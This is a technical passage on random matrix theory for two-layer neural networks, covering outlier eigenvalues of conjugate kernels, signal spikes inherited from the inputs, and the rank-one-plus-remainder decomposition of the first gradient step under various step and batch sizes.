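Here R is the test error against the noiseless target, and ‖P>₁f⋆‖² is the mean square of the nonlinear remainder. The subscripts on R stand for ridge regression with the initial conjugate kernel, with the initial neural tangent kernel, and with any smooth enough kernel that depends only on ⟨x, x′⟩/d or ‖x − x′‖²/d.

The bound is about 7 per cent of the target's variance for tanh and 27 per cent for ReLU. For g(z) = z² − 1, the bound equals the full variance, so these methods can do no better than predicting a constant.

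The restriction to linear functions comes from having only order d samples. A general quadratic function of d variables has about d²/2 coefficients, and Ba and colleagues cite results showing that, for inputs on a sphere, learning more than a linear function takes order d² samples. They also extend Gaussian equivalence to features trained with a constant step size, so training does not automatically remove the restriction.

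### Outliers caused by the activation

Subtracting the mean of σ removes the very large eigenvalue that ReLU would otherwise produce, but the quadratic term can still create outliers, which carry no information about the target. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, studied these outliers for very smooth activations, with weights and inputs whose entries are independent and have zero mean and third moment but need not be Gaussian.

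If c₂ = 0, the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk. If c₁ = 0 instead, and σ has variance one, their formulas reduce to Johnstone's spiked model with spike strength

ℓ = (m₄ − 1)c₂²N/d,

where m₄ is the fourth moment of the weight entries or of the input entries, whichever is larger, after scaling both to variance one. The threshold and the outlier's position are then those of the BBP transition with γ = N/n. For Gaussian entries m₄ = 3, which recovers the strength 2c₂²N/d found above.

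The fourth moment matters because it controls how much the lengths of the vectors vary. A longer than average input gives every ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ a larger variance. If c₂ is not zero, this shifts the average of σ over the hidden units, so the units rise or fall together with the length of the input. Similarly, a unit with a longer than average weight vector has a nonzero mean over the inputs. Each effect adds a rank-one term, so there can be two outliers. Subtracting each unit's mean would remove only the second effect. If the entries are ±1, then m₄ = 1 and all the vectors have the same length, so the spike vanishes.

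Benigni and Péché show this in simulations with σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, N = d, n = 10d and inputs with entries ±1. No outlier appeared when the weights also had entries ±1. One appeared when three quarters of the weight distribution was Gaussian, and it moved further out when the weights were fully Gaussian. Their formula puts these outliers at 1.98 and 2.20, above a bulk that ends at 1.73.

For activations with both a linear and a quadratic part, Benigni and Péché match the largest eigenvalue to that of a linear random matrix but give no explicit threshold. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*, have a more precise result for Gaussian weights and noise. An uninformative outlier can appear only if

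2c₂² > c₁²(1 + √(d/n)).

Such an outlier can therefore appear only if the quadratic part of σ has more variance than the linear part. For centred ReLU, the quadratic part accounts for about 23 per cent of the variance and the linear part for about 73 per cent, so no such outlier appears at any ratio of n to d. The same holds for centred GELU, a smooth activation similar to ReLU. Assuming that σ is odd is convenient for proofs, but common activations can violate this assumption without producing these outliers.

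### Spikes inherited from the inputs

Real inputs are rarely isotropic. For example, if they fall into a few clusters, their covariance has spikes. Wang and colleagues worked out what happens to these spikes in a network with several random layers. They assume that σ has mean zero, variance one, c₁ ≠ 0 and c₂ = 0, and that the inputs, scaled to length about one, are nearly orthogonal to each other.

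It is easier here to follow the n × n conjugate kernel. Let K be the kernel of one layer, or the matrix of input inner products at the start, and let the next layer have N units. Given the previous layer, these units are N independent samples of a vector with n coordinates, one for each input. By the Hermite argument above, with inputs and weights exchanged, the covariance of that vector is approximately c₁²K + (1 − c₁²)I. An outlier λ of K therefore passes through a layer in two steps. It first becomes

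s = c₁²λ + 1 − c₁²,

and sampling noise then moves it as in the earlier formula for a spike on a general bulk. Here γ = n/N, and H is the limiting distribution of the bulk eigenvalues of c₁²K + (1 − c₁²)I. If s is too close to that bulk to meet the formula's condition, the bulk absorbs the outlier, and no later layer brings it back. Otherwise the squared overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and the original signal shrinks by the factor

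(1 − γ ∫ t²/(s − t)² dH(t)) / (1 + γ ∫ t/(s − t) dH(t)).

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three signals of strength 2, 1.18 and 1 in the inputs, n = 5,000, and 15,000 input dimensions and hidden units per layer. The activation is a rescaled arctan, for which c₁² is about 0.96. Their formulas give the following values:

| Stage | Bulk edge | Outliers | Squared overlap for the strongest signal |
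|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2.49 | 5.42, 2.97, 2.67 | 0.90 |
| After layer 1 | 3.49 | 5.68, 3.59 | 0.80 |
| After layer 2 | 4.37 | 5.96 | 0.70 |

The largest outlier eigenvalue increases at each layer while its eigenvector aligns less well with the signal, so a larger outlier does not mean a better-preserved signal. Its distance from the bulk matters more, because the edge of the bulk rises faster than the outlier does.

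Increasing the width reduces the loss of overlap. If N is much larger than n, both γ and the loss are close to zero. In simulations with tanh and widths from 2,048 to 10,240, the wider networks kept the class labels visible in the leading eigenvector through more layers. Wang and colleagues also found that gradient descent could restore a signal that random layers had weakened.

If the inputs have no spikes, no layer has an outlier. Wang and colleagues add that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel then stays bounded away from zero when n < N, so ridge regression has a well-defined solution as λ tends to zero.

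### When the linear formula is not enough

All the spikes in that theorem arise through the linear part of σ. Cranston and colleagues chose data for which the linear part does not help separate the classes. Their inputs form four equal Gaussian clusters centred at ru₁, −ru₁, ru₂ and −ru₂, where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and the noise has variance one in each coordinate. The first two clusters have label +1 and the other two have label −1, which makes this a version of the XOR problem. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear function of the input separates them, but the quadratic function ⟨u₁, x⟩² − ⟨u₂, x⟩² separates them well when r is large.

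Write an input as m + e, with m its cluster centre and e the noise. The quadratic equivalent replaces each feature by

σ(⟨w, m + e⟩) ≈ σ(⟨w, e⟩) + c₁⟨w, m⟩ + c₂⟨w, m⟩².

Cranston and colleagues prove that, if r grows no faster than n^(1/4), the error of this replacement for the whole feature matrix, divided by √N, vanishes in operator norm in the proportional limit. The first term gives the bulk and any uninformative outliers. The second, linear term has opposite signs for the clusters at ru₁ and −ru₁, although they share a label, while the third, quadratic term has the same sign for both. But ⟨w, m⟩ is of order r/√d, so in operator norm the linear term is of order r and the quadratic term is of order r²/√d, which vanishes in the limit when r is fixed.

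The outlier eigenvectors then separate the clusters but do not align with the labels. In a simulation with centred ReLU, n = 5,000, N = d = 15,000 and r = 6, two outliers appeared, and plotting the samples along their eigenvectors showed four separate clouds in the XOR arrangement. A linear classifier fails on these two coordinates but would work if they were squared first. The theorem concerns the alignment of outlier eigenvectors with the labels. The paper uses this alignment as a proxy for learnability, but the theorem does not bound test error.

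Raising r to 35 made the quadratic term large enough to matter. The two linear outliers moved out to about 154 and 153, and two more outliers appeared much closer to the bulk. The fourth eigenvector separated the classes, so someone who kept only the top two components would have missed the separation.

All of this requires c₂ ≠ 0. With tanh, which has c₂ = 0, only the two linear outliers separated from the bulk at r = 25, and the classes remained inseparable. An activation proportional to √(z² + 1) − 1 after centring, which has c₁ = 0, produced no outliers at r = 6 and two at r = 25, one of them aligned with the labels. Assuming c₂ = 0 therefore keeps uninformative outliers out of the spectrum, but it also removes the only part of σ that could make these labels linearly readable.

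More data can take the place of a stronger signal. When n and N both grow like d², the kernel behaves like a quadratic polynomial kernel, and a different quadratic equivalent applies. Averaged over the random weights, the kernel has an outlier aligned with the labels once

r⁴/4 > √(p/n), where p = d(d + 1)/2.

This is the BBP threshold of the spiked covariance model with spike strength r⁴/4 and the input dimension replaced by p, the number of quadratic monomials in d variables. A second threshold of the same kind determines whether the outlier survives at finite width. It survived in a simulation with d = 150, n = 15,000, N = 20,000 and r = 2.5. Cranston and colleagues first had to project out many other outliers, including d from the linear part of σ, but the projection uses the activation and the inputs, not the labels.

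They also obtained label alignment with r fixed and n proportional to d, by adding to W a rank-one spike along u₂ whose strength grows like N^(1/4).

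## The first gradient step as a rank-one matrix plus a remainder

Cranston and colleagues added that last spike to W by hand, but gradient descent also produces one. At random initialisation the gradient is very nearly rank-one, and its direction in input space comes from the labels. Ba and colleagues proved this in 2022, and much of the later work on trained features starts from their decomposition.

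### Splitting the slope of the activation

In matrix form, the scaled gradient is

G = (1/n₀) [a(y − f₀)ᵀ ∘ σ′(W₀Xᵀ)] X.

Here X is the n₀ × d matrix of inputs used for the gradient step, y is the vector of their labels, f₀ is the vector of the network's initial outputs on them, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The entry of σ′(W₀Xᵀ) in row j and column i is the slope of unit j's activation function on example i, which scales that example's contribution to the gradient for the unit's weights.

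Now write the slope as its Gaussian average plus a centred part:

σ′(z) = μ₁ + σ′⊥(z), with μ₁ = E[σ′(z)] and E[σ′⊥(z)] = 0.

As before, μ₁ is 0.606 for tanh and 1/2 for ReLU. ReLU is the simplest case, because σ′⊥ is +1/2 on the examples that activate a unit and −1/2 on the others. The average part gives every example a weight of 1/2 for every unit, and the centred part depends on which examples activate each unit.

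Substituting the split into G gives three terms:

G = μ₁aβᵀ + B − C, where

β = Xᵀy/n₀,

B = (1/n₀) [ayᵀ ∘ σ′⊥(W₀Xᵀ)] X,

C = (1/n₀) [af₀ᵀ ∘ σ′(W₀Xᵀ)] X.

The first term is the spike, and the remainder is Δ = B − C. β is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, so each of its coordinates measures the linear correlation between that input coordinate and the label. The spike moves unit j by ημ₁aⱼβ. The unit moves towards β if its readout weight aⱼ is positive and away from β if it is negative, by a distance proportional to |aⱼ|.

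The spike disappears if μ₁ = 0, which is the case for even activations such as σ(z) = z² − 1. Ba and colleagues note in a talk on the paper that many common activations are increasing, so their average slope, μ₁, cannot be zero.

### Bounding the two leftover terms

The term C is small because the network's initial outputs are small. Each output is 1/√N times a sum of N terms of size about 1/√N with random signs. The sum is of order one, so the output is of order 1/√N. The vector f₀ therefore has length of order one, whereas y has length of order √n₀. If L is the largest slope of σ, then

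‖C‖F ≤ (1/n₀) · L‖a‖‖f₀‖ · ‖X‖op.

The readout vector a has length about one and ‖X‖op is of order √n₀, so the bound is of order 1/√N and this term vanishes even in Frobenius norm.

The same argument does not work for B, because the labels are not small. Here the proof uses the centring of the slope. Taking the entrywise product of a matrix M with ayᵀ multiplies row j of M by aⱼ and column i by yᵢ. This can increase the operator norm by at most the largest |aⱼ| times the largest |yᵢ|, and so

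‖B‖op ≤ (1/n₀) · max|aⱼ| · ‖σ′⊥(W₀Xᵀ)‖op · max|yᵢ| · ‖X‖op.

In the proportional limit, the five factors have these sizes:

| Factor | Order |
|---|---|
| 1/n₀ | 1/N |
| Largest readout weight | 1/√N, up to logarithms |
| Centred slope matrix | √N |
| Largest label | 1, up to logarithms |
| Input matrix | √N |

The product of the norms is of order 1/√N up to logarithmic factors. These factors appear because the largest of N Gaussian numbers exceeds a typical one by a factor of about √(2 log N). Moniri and Hassani use the same product of norms for the corresponding term in their two-step analysis.

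The middle factor is the hard one to bound. For tanh with N = n₀ = 10,000, a matrix with every entry equal to μ₁ has operator norm 0.606 × 10,000 = 6,060. The centred slopes have standard deviation 0.31, and a matrix of independent centred entries with that standard deviation would have operator norm of only about 62, since entries of random sign largely cancel. The actual entries are not independent, because those in the same row share a weight vector and those in the same column share an input. Ba and colleagues get a bound of the same order from a lemma of Fan and Wang, which requires W₀ to have bounded operator norm and rows of length close to one. Without the centring, the bound on B would be larger by a factor of order √N and would not vanish.

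Proposition 2 of Ba and colleagues combines these estimates with a lower bound on the size of the spike. There are constants c and C such that, for all large n₀, d and N in the proportional limit,

‖G − μ₁aβᵀ‖op ≤ (C log² n₀ / √n₀) · ‖G‖op

with probability at least 1 − n₀ exp(−c log² n₀). The chance of failure falls faster than any power of n₀. The proposition assumes Gaussian inputs, Gaussian W₀ and a, a target that is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded), and an activation with mean zero, μ₁ ≠ 0 and three bounded derivatives.

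Ba and colleagues note that the argument also works if the squared error is replaced by any differentiable loss whose derivative is Lipschitz, such as the logistic loss. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) obtains the same kind of split when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians.

The gradient's single dominant direction, set by the labels, depends partly on the inputs having no preferred direction of their own. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) extends the proposition to input covariances that contain a spike, and to other losses and initial scalings. If the input spike is weak enough, the gradient is still approximately rank one, but its direction may be that of the input spike instead of the one set by the labels. If the input spike is moderately strong, the gradient is approximately rank two.

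### Equal Frobenius norms, unequal operator norms

When n₀ is proportional to d, the entries of the remainder B are of the same order as those of the spike. The spike's entry for unit j and input coordinate k is μ₁aⱼβₖ. Since aⱼ is typically about 1/√N and βₖ about 1/√d, this entry is of order 1/√(Nd). The corresponding entry of B is aⱼ times an average of n₀ terms yᵢσ′⊥(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩)xᵢₖ. These terms are of order one with means close to zero, so their average is of order 1/√n₀ and the entry is of order 1/√(Nn₀). Each matrix has Nd entries, so both have Frobenius norm of order one.

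Every row of the spike is a multiple of β, so its Frobenius and operator norms are equal. The rows of B point in nearly unrelated directions because each unit has its own pattern of slopes. B's squared Frobenius norm is therefore spread over a number of singular values proportional to N, each about 1/√N.

For tanh, the squared Frobenius norm of the remainder is approximately

‖Δ‖F² ≈ (d/n₀) · E[y²] · Var(σ′(z)),

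and the variance of the slope is about 0.098. Suppose the target is ReLU, g(z) = max(0, z), so that E[y²] = 0.5 without label noise, and suppose n₀ = 4d. The remainder then has Frobenius norm 0.11, against 0.37 for the spike. With d = 5,000 and N = 10,000, a Gaussian matrix with independent entries and Frobenius norm 0.11 would have operator norm of about 0.003. The actual remainder is somewhat larger, because units with large readout weights have longer rows. If all the dimensions grow a hundredfold, 0.11 and 0.37 stay where they are, while the operator norm of the remainder falls about tenfold.

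The proposition uses the operator norm because, in Frobenius norm, the relative error of the rank-one approximation stays fixed as the width grows. If the step size is constant, the scaled remainder ηΔ vanishes in operator norm along with Δ, but if the step size grows, ηΔ may not vanish.

### How closely β points to the target

Let g₁ = E[zg(z)] be the first Hermite coefficient of the target function. The average of yx over the input distribution is g₁w⋆. The sample average β equals this vector plus sampling noise, whose coordinates each have variance of about E[y²]/n₀. Over d coordinates, the noise has squared length (d/n₀)E[y²], and almost none of it lies along w⋆. Therefore

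‖β‖² → g₁² + (d/n₀)E[y²],

⟨β, w⋆⟩² / ‖β‖² → g₁² / (g₁² + (d/n₀)E[y²]).

Moniri and colleagues state the overlap in this form, with the label noise included in E[y²]. The noise term also includes the nonlinear part of the target, because it varies from example to example without contributing to the average direction. For the ReLU target g₁ = 0.5, so with n₀ = 4d the squared length of β is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 and the squared overlap is 2/3. The angle between β and w⋆ is then about 35 degrees, compared with about 55 degrees when n₀ = d. The angle tends to zero only if n₀ grows faster than d.

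If g₁ = 0, the average of yx is zero and β consists entirely of sampling noise. Its length does not vanish, but its overlap with w⋆ is of order 1/√d, as for a random direction. Every even target, such as g(z) = |z| or z² − 1, has g₁ = 0. The spike uses the average slope μ₁ for every unit, so it can capture only linear correlation between inputs and labels.

When the target has no linear part, the information about it is in the remainder, and more samples can raise it above the sampling noise. Let the target have mean zero and information exponent ℓ. If the matching Hermite coefficient of σ is nonzero, the expected gradient of unit j, without the common factor aⱼ, has a component along w⋆ proportional to ⟨wⱼ, w⋆⟩^(ℓ−1), which is about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2). The sampling noise in that unit's gradient has length about √(d/n₀). The two are comparable when n₀ is about d^ℓ, which agrees with what Dandi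 and colleagues (2023) proved for a single step. If n₀ is smaller than d^ℓ by some power of d, only a vanishing share of each unit's weight vector lies along the target's directions after the step. With order d^ℓ samples and a suitably larger step size, that share does not vanish.

The formula for β also explains why a first step with n₀ proportional to d learns only one direction of a target that depends on several. The average of yx is a single vector, however many directions the target depends on. For the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂², an example from Dandi and colleagues, this vector is (1, 1) in the first two coordinates, so the step learns that direction but not the perpendicular one, (1, −1).

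### The outlier in the updated weights

After a step with constant η, the weights are

W₁ = W₀ + ημ₁aβᵀ + ηΔ.

The formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi require a rank-one term that is independent of W₀. The spike is independent of W₀ because a was drawn separately from W₀ and β depends only on the inputs and labels. Only the remainder Δ depends on W₀, and it is small in operator norm.

Since a has length close to one, the strength of the spike is

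θ = ημ₁‖β‖ → ημ₁√(g₁² + (d/n₀)E[y²]).

Write κ = N/d as before, and let v̂ be the top right singular vector of W₁, the one in input space. Theorem 3 in the full version of Ba and colleagues' paper states that the largest singular value of W₁ follows the earlier formula for a rank-one term of strength θ. It becomes an outlier, at √((1 + θ²)(κ + θ²)) / θ, if θ > κ^(1/4), and in that case

⟨v̂, w⋆⟩² → [g₁² / (g₁² + (d/n₀)E[y²])] · [1 − (κ + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1))].

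Otherwise there is no outlier and the alignment tends to zero. The printed definition of θ omits the label noise, but the proof's calculation and E[y²] here both include it.

The alignment is the product of two squared overlaps, each reduced by a separate source of error. The squared overlap of β with w⋆ is below one because the batch is finite, and that of v̂ with β is below one because the random weights W₀ perturb the singular vector. Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so the part of v̂ perpendicular to β is random relative to w⋆ and adds nothing in the limit. Ba and colleagues reach the same result through a 2 × 2 determinant and an extra identity for w⋆, which the classical theorem does not cover because the target direction enters only through β.

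Since η‖Δ‖op tends to zero while the gap between the outlier and the bulk stays fixed, the perturbation bounds for singular values and vectors imply that W₁ has the same outlier and outlier direction as W₀ + ημ₁aβᵀ in the limit. The second and later singular values converge to their values at initialisation, and so does the histogram of singular values.

For tanh units, the ReLU target, N = 2d, n₀ = 4d and no label noise, μ₁‖β‖ = 0.606 × 0.612 = 0.371. The threshold is 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19, so an outlier appears only when η exceeds about 3.2. At η = 4 the spike has strength 1.48, and the outlier lies at 2.47, just above the bulk edge of 2.41. The squared overlap of v̂ with β is 0.40, and multiplying by 2/3 gives a squared alignment with w⋆ of 0.27. On the hidden-unit side, the squared overlap with a is about 0.31.

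Changing the number of samples in this example has two effects that pull against each other:

| n₀/d | Squared overlap of β with w⋆ | Smallest η for an outlier | Outlier at η = 4 | Squared alignment at η = 4 | Squared alignment at η = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.27 | 2.80 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 3.21 | 2.47 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 3.70 | 2.42 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

A larger batch makes β more accurate but also shorter, because it contains less noise, and a shorter β gives a weaker spike. At η = 8, the spike is well above the threshold in all three cases, so the gain in accuracy matters more and larger batches give better alignment. At η = 4, sixteen samples per dimension give worse alignment than four, because the outlier barely separates from the bulk. The formula of Ba and colleagues gives an alignment of only 0.04 at η = 4 as n₀/d → ∞, so their remark that alignment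 is greatest in this limit for a given step size fails near the threshold. A comparison of batch sizes at a fixed step size therefore depends on how far each one is from the threshold.

Ba and colleagues plot the singular values for nearly the same example, with label noise of standard deviation 0.2, and find an outlier. The caption gives η = 2, for which the formula gives θ ≈ 0.75. This is well below 1.19, so there should be no outlier. The discrepancy may come from a factor of two in the loss. The main text defines the squared error with a factor of 1/2, but the abstract omits the factor, and omitting it would double the gradient. A step of η = 2 would then act like η = 4, and the formula would put the outlier at 2.48.

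An outlier can appear in the weights even when the network has learned nothing about the target. With g(z) = |z| as the target instead of ReLU and the other settings unchanged, g₁ = 0 and E[y²] = 1, so β is pure sampling noise with length 0.5. An outlier still appears once η exceeds about 3.9, but its singular vector follows the chance correlations between inputs and labels in that one batch, and its alignment with w⋆ tends to zero. Labels of pure noise with variance one would produce an outlier in the same place.

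## Step sizes and batch sizes for which the remainder vanishes

A gradient step adds ηΔ to the random part of the weights. When n₀ is proportional to d, Δ has operator norm of order 1/√N up to logarithms, so a step size of η = N^α gives

η‖Δ‖op ≈ N^(α−1/2), up to logarithms.

For α < 1/2, the trained weights are the initial weights plus a rank-one spike and a remainder that tends to zero. At the maximal update scaling, α = 1/2, the remainder changes the bulk unless the batch size grows faster than d.

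### Spike and remainder at each step size

The initial weights W₀ have operator norm of order one and Frobenius norm of order √N. Dividing the norms of the two parts of the update by these values gives the following orders of magnitude, for n₀ proportional to d and without logarithms:

| Norm relative to W₀ | α = 0 | 0 < α < 1/2 | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike, operator norm | 1 | N^α | N^(1/2) |
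| Spike, Frobenius norm | N^(−1/2) | N^(α−1/2) | 1 |
| Remainder, operator norm | N^(−1/2) | N^(α−1/2) | 1 |
| Remainder, Frobenius norm | N^(−1/2) | N^(α−1/2) | 1 |

Relative to W₀, the remainder has the same size in operator and Frobenius norm because, like W₀, it is spread over many singular values. The rank-one spike is √N times larger relative to W₀ in operator norm than in Frobenius norm.

At these step sizes, the Frobenius norm of ηΔ is of order N^α, which is constant at α = 0 and grows for every α > 0. It tends to zero only relative to the size of W₀.

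The convergence can also be very slow. At α = 0.4 the rate is N^(−0.1), which is 0.40 for N = 10,000 and 0.25 for N = 1,000,000. Reducing it tenfold requires a network 10¹⁰ times wider. So for step sizes just below the maximal one, we may learn little from the theorems about the remainder in a network of realistic width.

The remainder can vanish even when β consists almost entirely of sampling noise, in which case the spike contains almost no information about the target. This happens, for example, with constant η and n₀ = d^(3/4). When n₀ is much smaller than d, the operator norm of Δ is about √d/n₀, so in this example ηΔ vanishes like d^(−1/4).

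### Remainder, histogram and test error

Even if ηΔ vanishes in operator norm and the limiting histogram of singular values stays the same, the test error can change.

When n₀ is proportional to d, the gradient bound of Ba and colleagues implies that ηΔ vanishes in operator norm for every α < 1/2. The earlier comparison of W₁ with W₀ + ημ₁aβᵀ therefore extends from a constant step size to all step sizes with α < 1/2.

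The histogram needs only that ‖ηΔ‖F²/d tends to zero. By the earlier formula for the Frobenius norm of Δ,

‖ηΔ‖F²/d ≈ (η²/d) · (d/n₀) · E[y²] · Var(σ′(z)).

This expression vanishes for α < 1/2 when n₀ is proportional to d. At α = 1/2 the factor η²/d stays constant, but the expression still vanishes if n₀/d tends to infinity, however slowly.

The test error after ridge regression stays at its initial value for every target only if η itself tends to zero. Ba and colleagues prove for odd activations that a constant step size lowers the limiting error whenever μ₁ and g₁ are both nonzero. The remainder still vanishes and the histogram of the weights does not change, so the spike alone causes the drop. If g₁ = 0, their formula gives no improvement, although a large enough constant step still produces an outlier in the weights. So neither an unchanged histogram nor a new outlier shows whether the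 test error has changed.

### The largest step with a batch proportional to d

Write s = η/√N, which stays constant at α = 1/2. The squared Frobenius norm of ηΔ is then about

N · s² · (d/n₀) · E[y²] · Var(σ′(z)).

A matrix with at most d nonzero singular values has an operator norm of at least its Frobenius norm divided by √d. When n₀ and N are proportional to d, this lower bound is a positive constant unless σ is linear or the labels are zero. So the remainder does not vanish, and sharpening the upper bound would not change this.

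Cui and colleagues handle it by replacing the trained network with a spiked random features model. This is a two-layer network with fixed first-layer weights

W̄ + r·uvᵀ,

in which only the readout is trained. The rows of W̄ are independent and uniform on the sphere of squared radius c, the bulk variance. The unit vector v is the spike's direction in input space, u has one entry of order one per hidden unit, and r is the spike strength. The last parameter is the alignment γ = ⟨v, w⋆⟩, which is unrelated to the ratio d/n written γ earlier.

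To match this model to a trained network, Cui and colleagues take all the initial readout weights equal to 1/√N, so that the spike moves every unit by the same vector and every entry of u is 1. They then set c to the average squared row length of W₀ + ηΔ, r to the length of the spike in each row, and v to the direction of β. Their Result 3.1 gives the limits of the three parameters. In the notation used here,

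c = 1 + s²(d/n₀) · E[y²] · Var(σ′(z)),

r = sμ₁√(g₁² + (d/n₀)E[y²]),

γ = g₁ / √(g₁² + (d/n₀)E[y²]).

The last two quantities, r and γ², also appear in the first gradient step. r is the operator norm of the spike divided by √N, and γ² is the squared overlap of β with w⋆. Cui and colleagues express the step size as the plain step divided by d, or sN/d.

For a tanh activation, a tanh target without label noise, N = d and s = 1, the formulas give:

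| n₀/d | Bulk variance c | Spike strength r | Alignment γ | Angle between β and w⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.038 | 0.528 | 0.694 | 46° |
| 10 | 1.004 | 0.386 | 0.950 | 18° |
| 100 | 1.0004 | 0.369 | 0.995 | 6° |

Larger batches improve the direction of the spike much more than they change the bulk. They also reduce the norm of β, which weakens the spike, but at this step size it remains well above the bulk. With N = 10,000, the operator norm of the spike is 52.8 in the first row and 36.9 in the last, while the largest singular value of W₀ is about 2.

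In the first row, the remainder adds just under 4 per cent to the variance of the bulk. If the remainder were a Gaussian matrix with independent entries, its operator norm would be about 0.39, but the edge of the bulk would move only from 2 to 2.04. The edge moves so little because the remainder is nearly uncorrelated with W₀, so their variances add, whereas the perturbation bound covers the worst case, in which their norms add.

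The variance of the remainder grows with the square of the step size. At s = 5 and n₀ = d, c is about 1.96, so the remainder contributes almost as much variance as the initial weights. The remainder's variance also depends on the activation, because the variance of the slope is 0.098 for tanh and 0.25 for ReLU. With the same labels, batch and step size, the remainder therefore has about 2.5 times as much variance in a ReLU network as in a tanh network. A linear activation has a constant slope, so c = 1 for every batch size.

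### The bulk is not isotropic

Unlike the rows of W̄, the remainder has a preferred direction. To support their model, Cui and colleagues cite a result of Dandi and colleagues (2023) that the rows of the remainder are asymptotically nearly orthogonal and have vanishing overlap with w⋆. They acknowledge that their model ignores any further structure in the covariance of the rows.

Rows can be nearly orthogonal and still have such structure. If the rows are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance Σ/d, the inner product of two rows has a typical size of √(Tr Σ²)/d, which is of order 1/√d when the eigenvalues of Σ are bounded. If half the eigenvalues are 0.5 and half are 1.5, inner products are only about 12 per cent larger than for Σ = I. The rows are nearly orthogonal in both cases, but the bulk spectra differ, as in the earlier example with the same eigenvalues.

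The remainder has a preferred direction because every hidden unit uses the same batch. Up to the small term from the network's initial output, row j of ηΔ is

(ηaⱼ/n₀) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′⊥(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ.

Each unit's remainder is a linear combination of the n₀ inputs in the batch, with coefficients that differ between units. If n₀ = d/2, the inputs span only half of the input space, and the remainder adds nothing in the other half. The isotropic model instead spreads the same variance over all d directions.

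Dandi and colleagues (2024) calculate the covariance of a row of W₀ + ηΔ over the random initial weights, with the batch and the readout weights held fixed. For an odd activation it is, after multiplication by d and up to an error that vanishes in operator norm,

I + η²aⱼ² [(d/n₀) · Var(σ′(z)) · M + q·ββᵀ], where M = (1/n₀) Σᵢ yᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and q is a constant proportional to the square of the activation's third Hermite coefficient. The matrix M is a sample covariance of the inputs in which each example has weight yᵢ². In the proportional limit its eigenvalues stay spread out, for the same reason that those of an ordinary sample covariance do. Even its average over batches need not be a multiple of the identity, since the labels depend on ⟨w⋆, x⟩ and the weights yᵢ² can favour the direction w⋆. Averaging the eigenvalues of this covariance recovers the bulk variance c of Cui and colleagues, because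 the term in ββᵀ has rank one and makes no difference to the average.

Suppose every label is 1 or −1, so that M is exactly a sample covariance matrix. With tanh units, readout weights of 1/√N, s = 1 and n₀ = d, the eigenvalues of M fill the interval from 0 to 4. Without its rank-one term, the row covariance then has eigenvalues between 1 and 1.39, while the isotropic model sets them all to 1.098. At n₀ = 100d, the row covariance's eigenvalues lie between 1.0008 and 1.0012, so treating them as equal causes little error. A larger batch makes the isotropic model more accurate because it both shrinks the factor d/n₀ and brings M closer to a multiple of the identity.

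An activation that is not odd also has terms involving c₂. The largest for small steps is

4c₂ηaⱼ · (1/n₀) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

which is linear in the step size, whereas the terms for an odd activation are quadratic. Its sign depends on the sign of aⱼ, so units with positive and negative readout weights acquire different bulk covariances. A single matrix with identically distributed rows does not describe such a network.

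In simulations with d = 2,000, Cui and colleagues nevertheless found that the isotropic model closely predicted the test errors of trained networks. One likely reason is that their plotted examples use tanh with a plain step of size d, for which the remainder contributes little variance at ordinary batch sizes. A large step with a small batch would be a harder test. In the example with labels of ±1, the range from 1 to 1.39 widens at s = 5 to between 1 and about 10.8.

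### A slightly larger batch

Lemma 3.1 of Dandi and colleagues (2024) gives conditions under which the isotropic description becomes exact at the largest step size. If n₀ is at least d^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0, it states that

‖W₁ − (W₀ + ημ₁g₁aw⋆ᵀ)‖op → 0.

The bulk is then the initial weight matrix itself, with c = 1, and the spike points along the target.

The product-of-norms bound used for a batch proportional to d is too weak to prove this. Once n₀ exceeds N and d, the centred slope matrix and the input matrix both have operator norms of order √n₀. The product of these norms is of order n₀, which cancels the factor 1/n₀, so the bound on Δ stays at order 1/√N however large the batch is. Multiplying by η = s√N gives a bound of constant order, which does not vanish.

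Dandi and colleagues (2024) instead write the main part of the remainder, B, as an average over examples,

B = (1/n₀) Σᵢ bᵢxᵢᵀ, with bᵢ = yᵢ · a ∘ σ′⊥(W₀xᵢ).

With W₀ and a fixed, the terms are independent rank-one matrices, so the random part of the average shrinks as the batch grows. A typical bᵢ has length of order one and xᵢ has length about √d. The matrix Bernstein inequality, which bounds the operator norm of a sum of independent random matrices, then puts the deviation of B from its mean at about √(log d / n₀). After multiplication by η, this becomes

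s√(N log d / n₀),

which tends to zero when n₀ = d^(1+ε) and N is proportional to d. The mean of B does not shrink with the batch, but for an odd activation its operator norm after multiplication by η is only of order 1/√d.

These estimates control the remainder, but replacing β with g₁w⋆ in the spike is a separate approximation that needs a much larger batch. The two vectors differ by a vector of length √((d/n₀)E[y²]), which the spike multiplies by ημ₁, a factor of order √N. The resulting error in the weights has operator norm of order d/√n₀, so it vanishes only if n₀ grows faster than d². For the tanh example with N = d = 10,000 and n₀ = 100d, the error is about 3.8, almost twice the largest singular value of W₀. The proof shows that the direction of β converges to w⋆, but this is not enough for the lemma as stated.

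A second rank-one term comes from the network's initial output f₀. It is negligible for a constant step, but at α = 1/2 it contributes approximately

−sμ₁²a(W₀ᵀa)ᵀ

to the weights. Its operator norm is about 0.37 for tanh with s = 1, and no increase in the batch removes it. The proof's formula for the output term keeps only the centred part of the slope and so omits this piece.

Both problems disappear if the spike keeps the vector that gradient descent actually produces:

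W₁ = W₀ + ημ₁aβ̃ᵀ + (a term that vanishes in operator norm), with β̃ = Xᵀ(y − f₀)/n₀.

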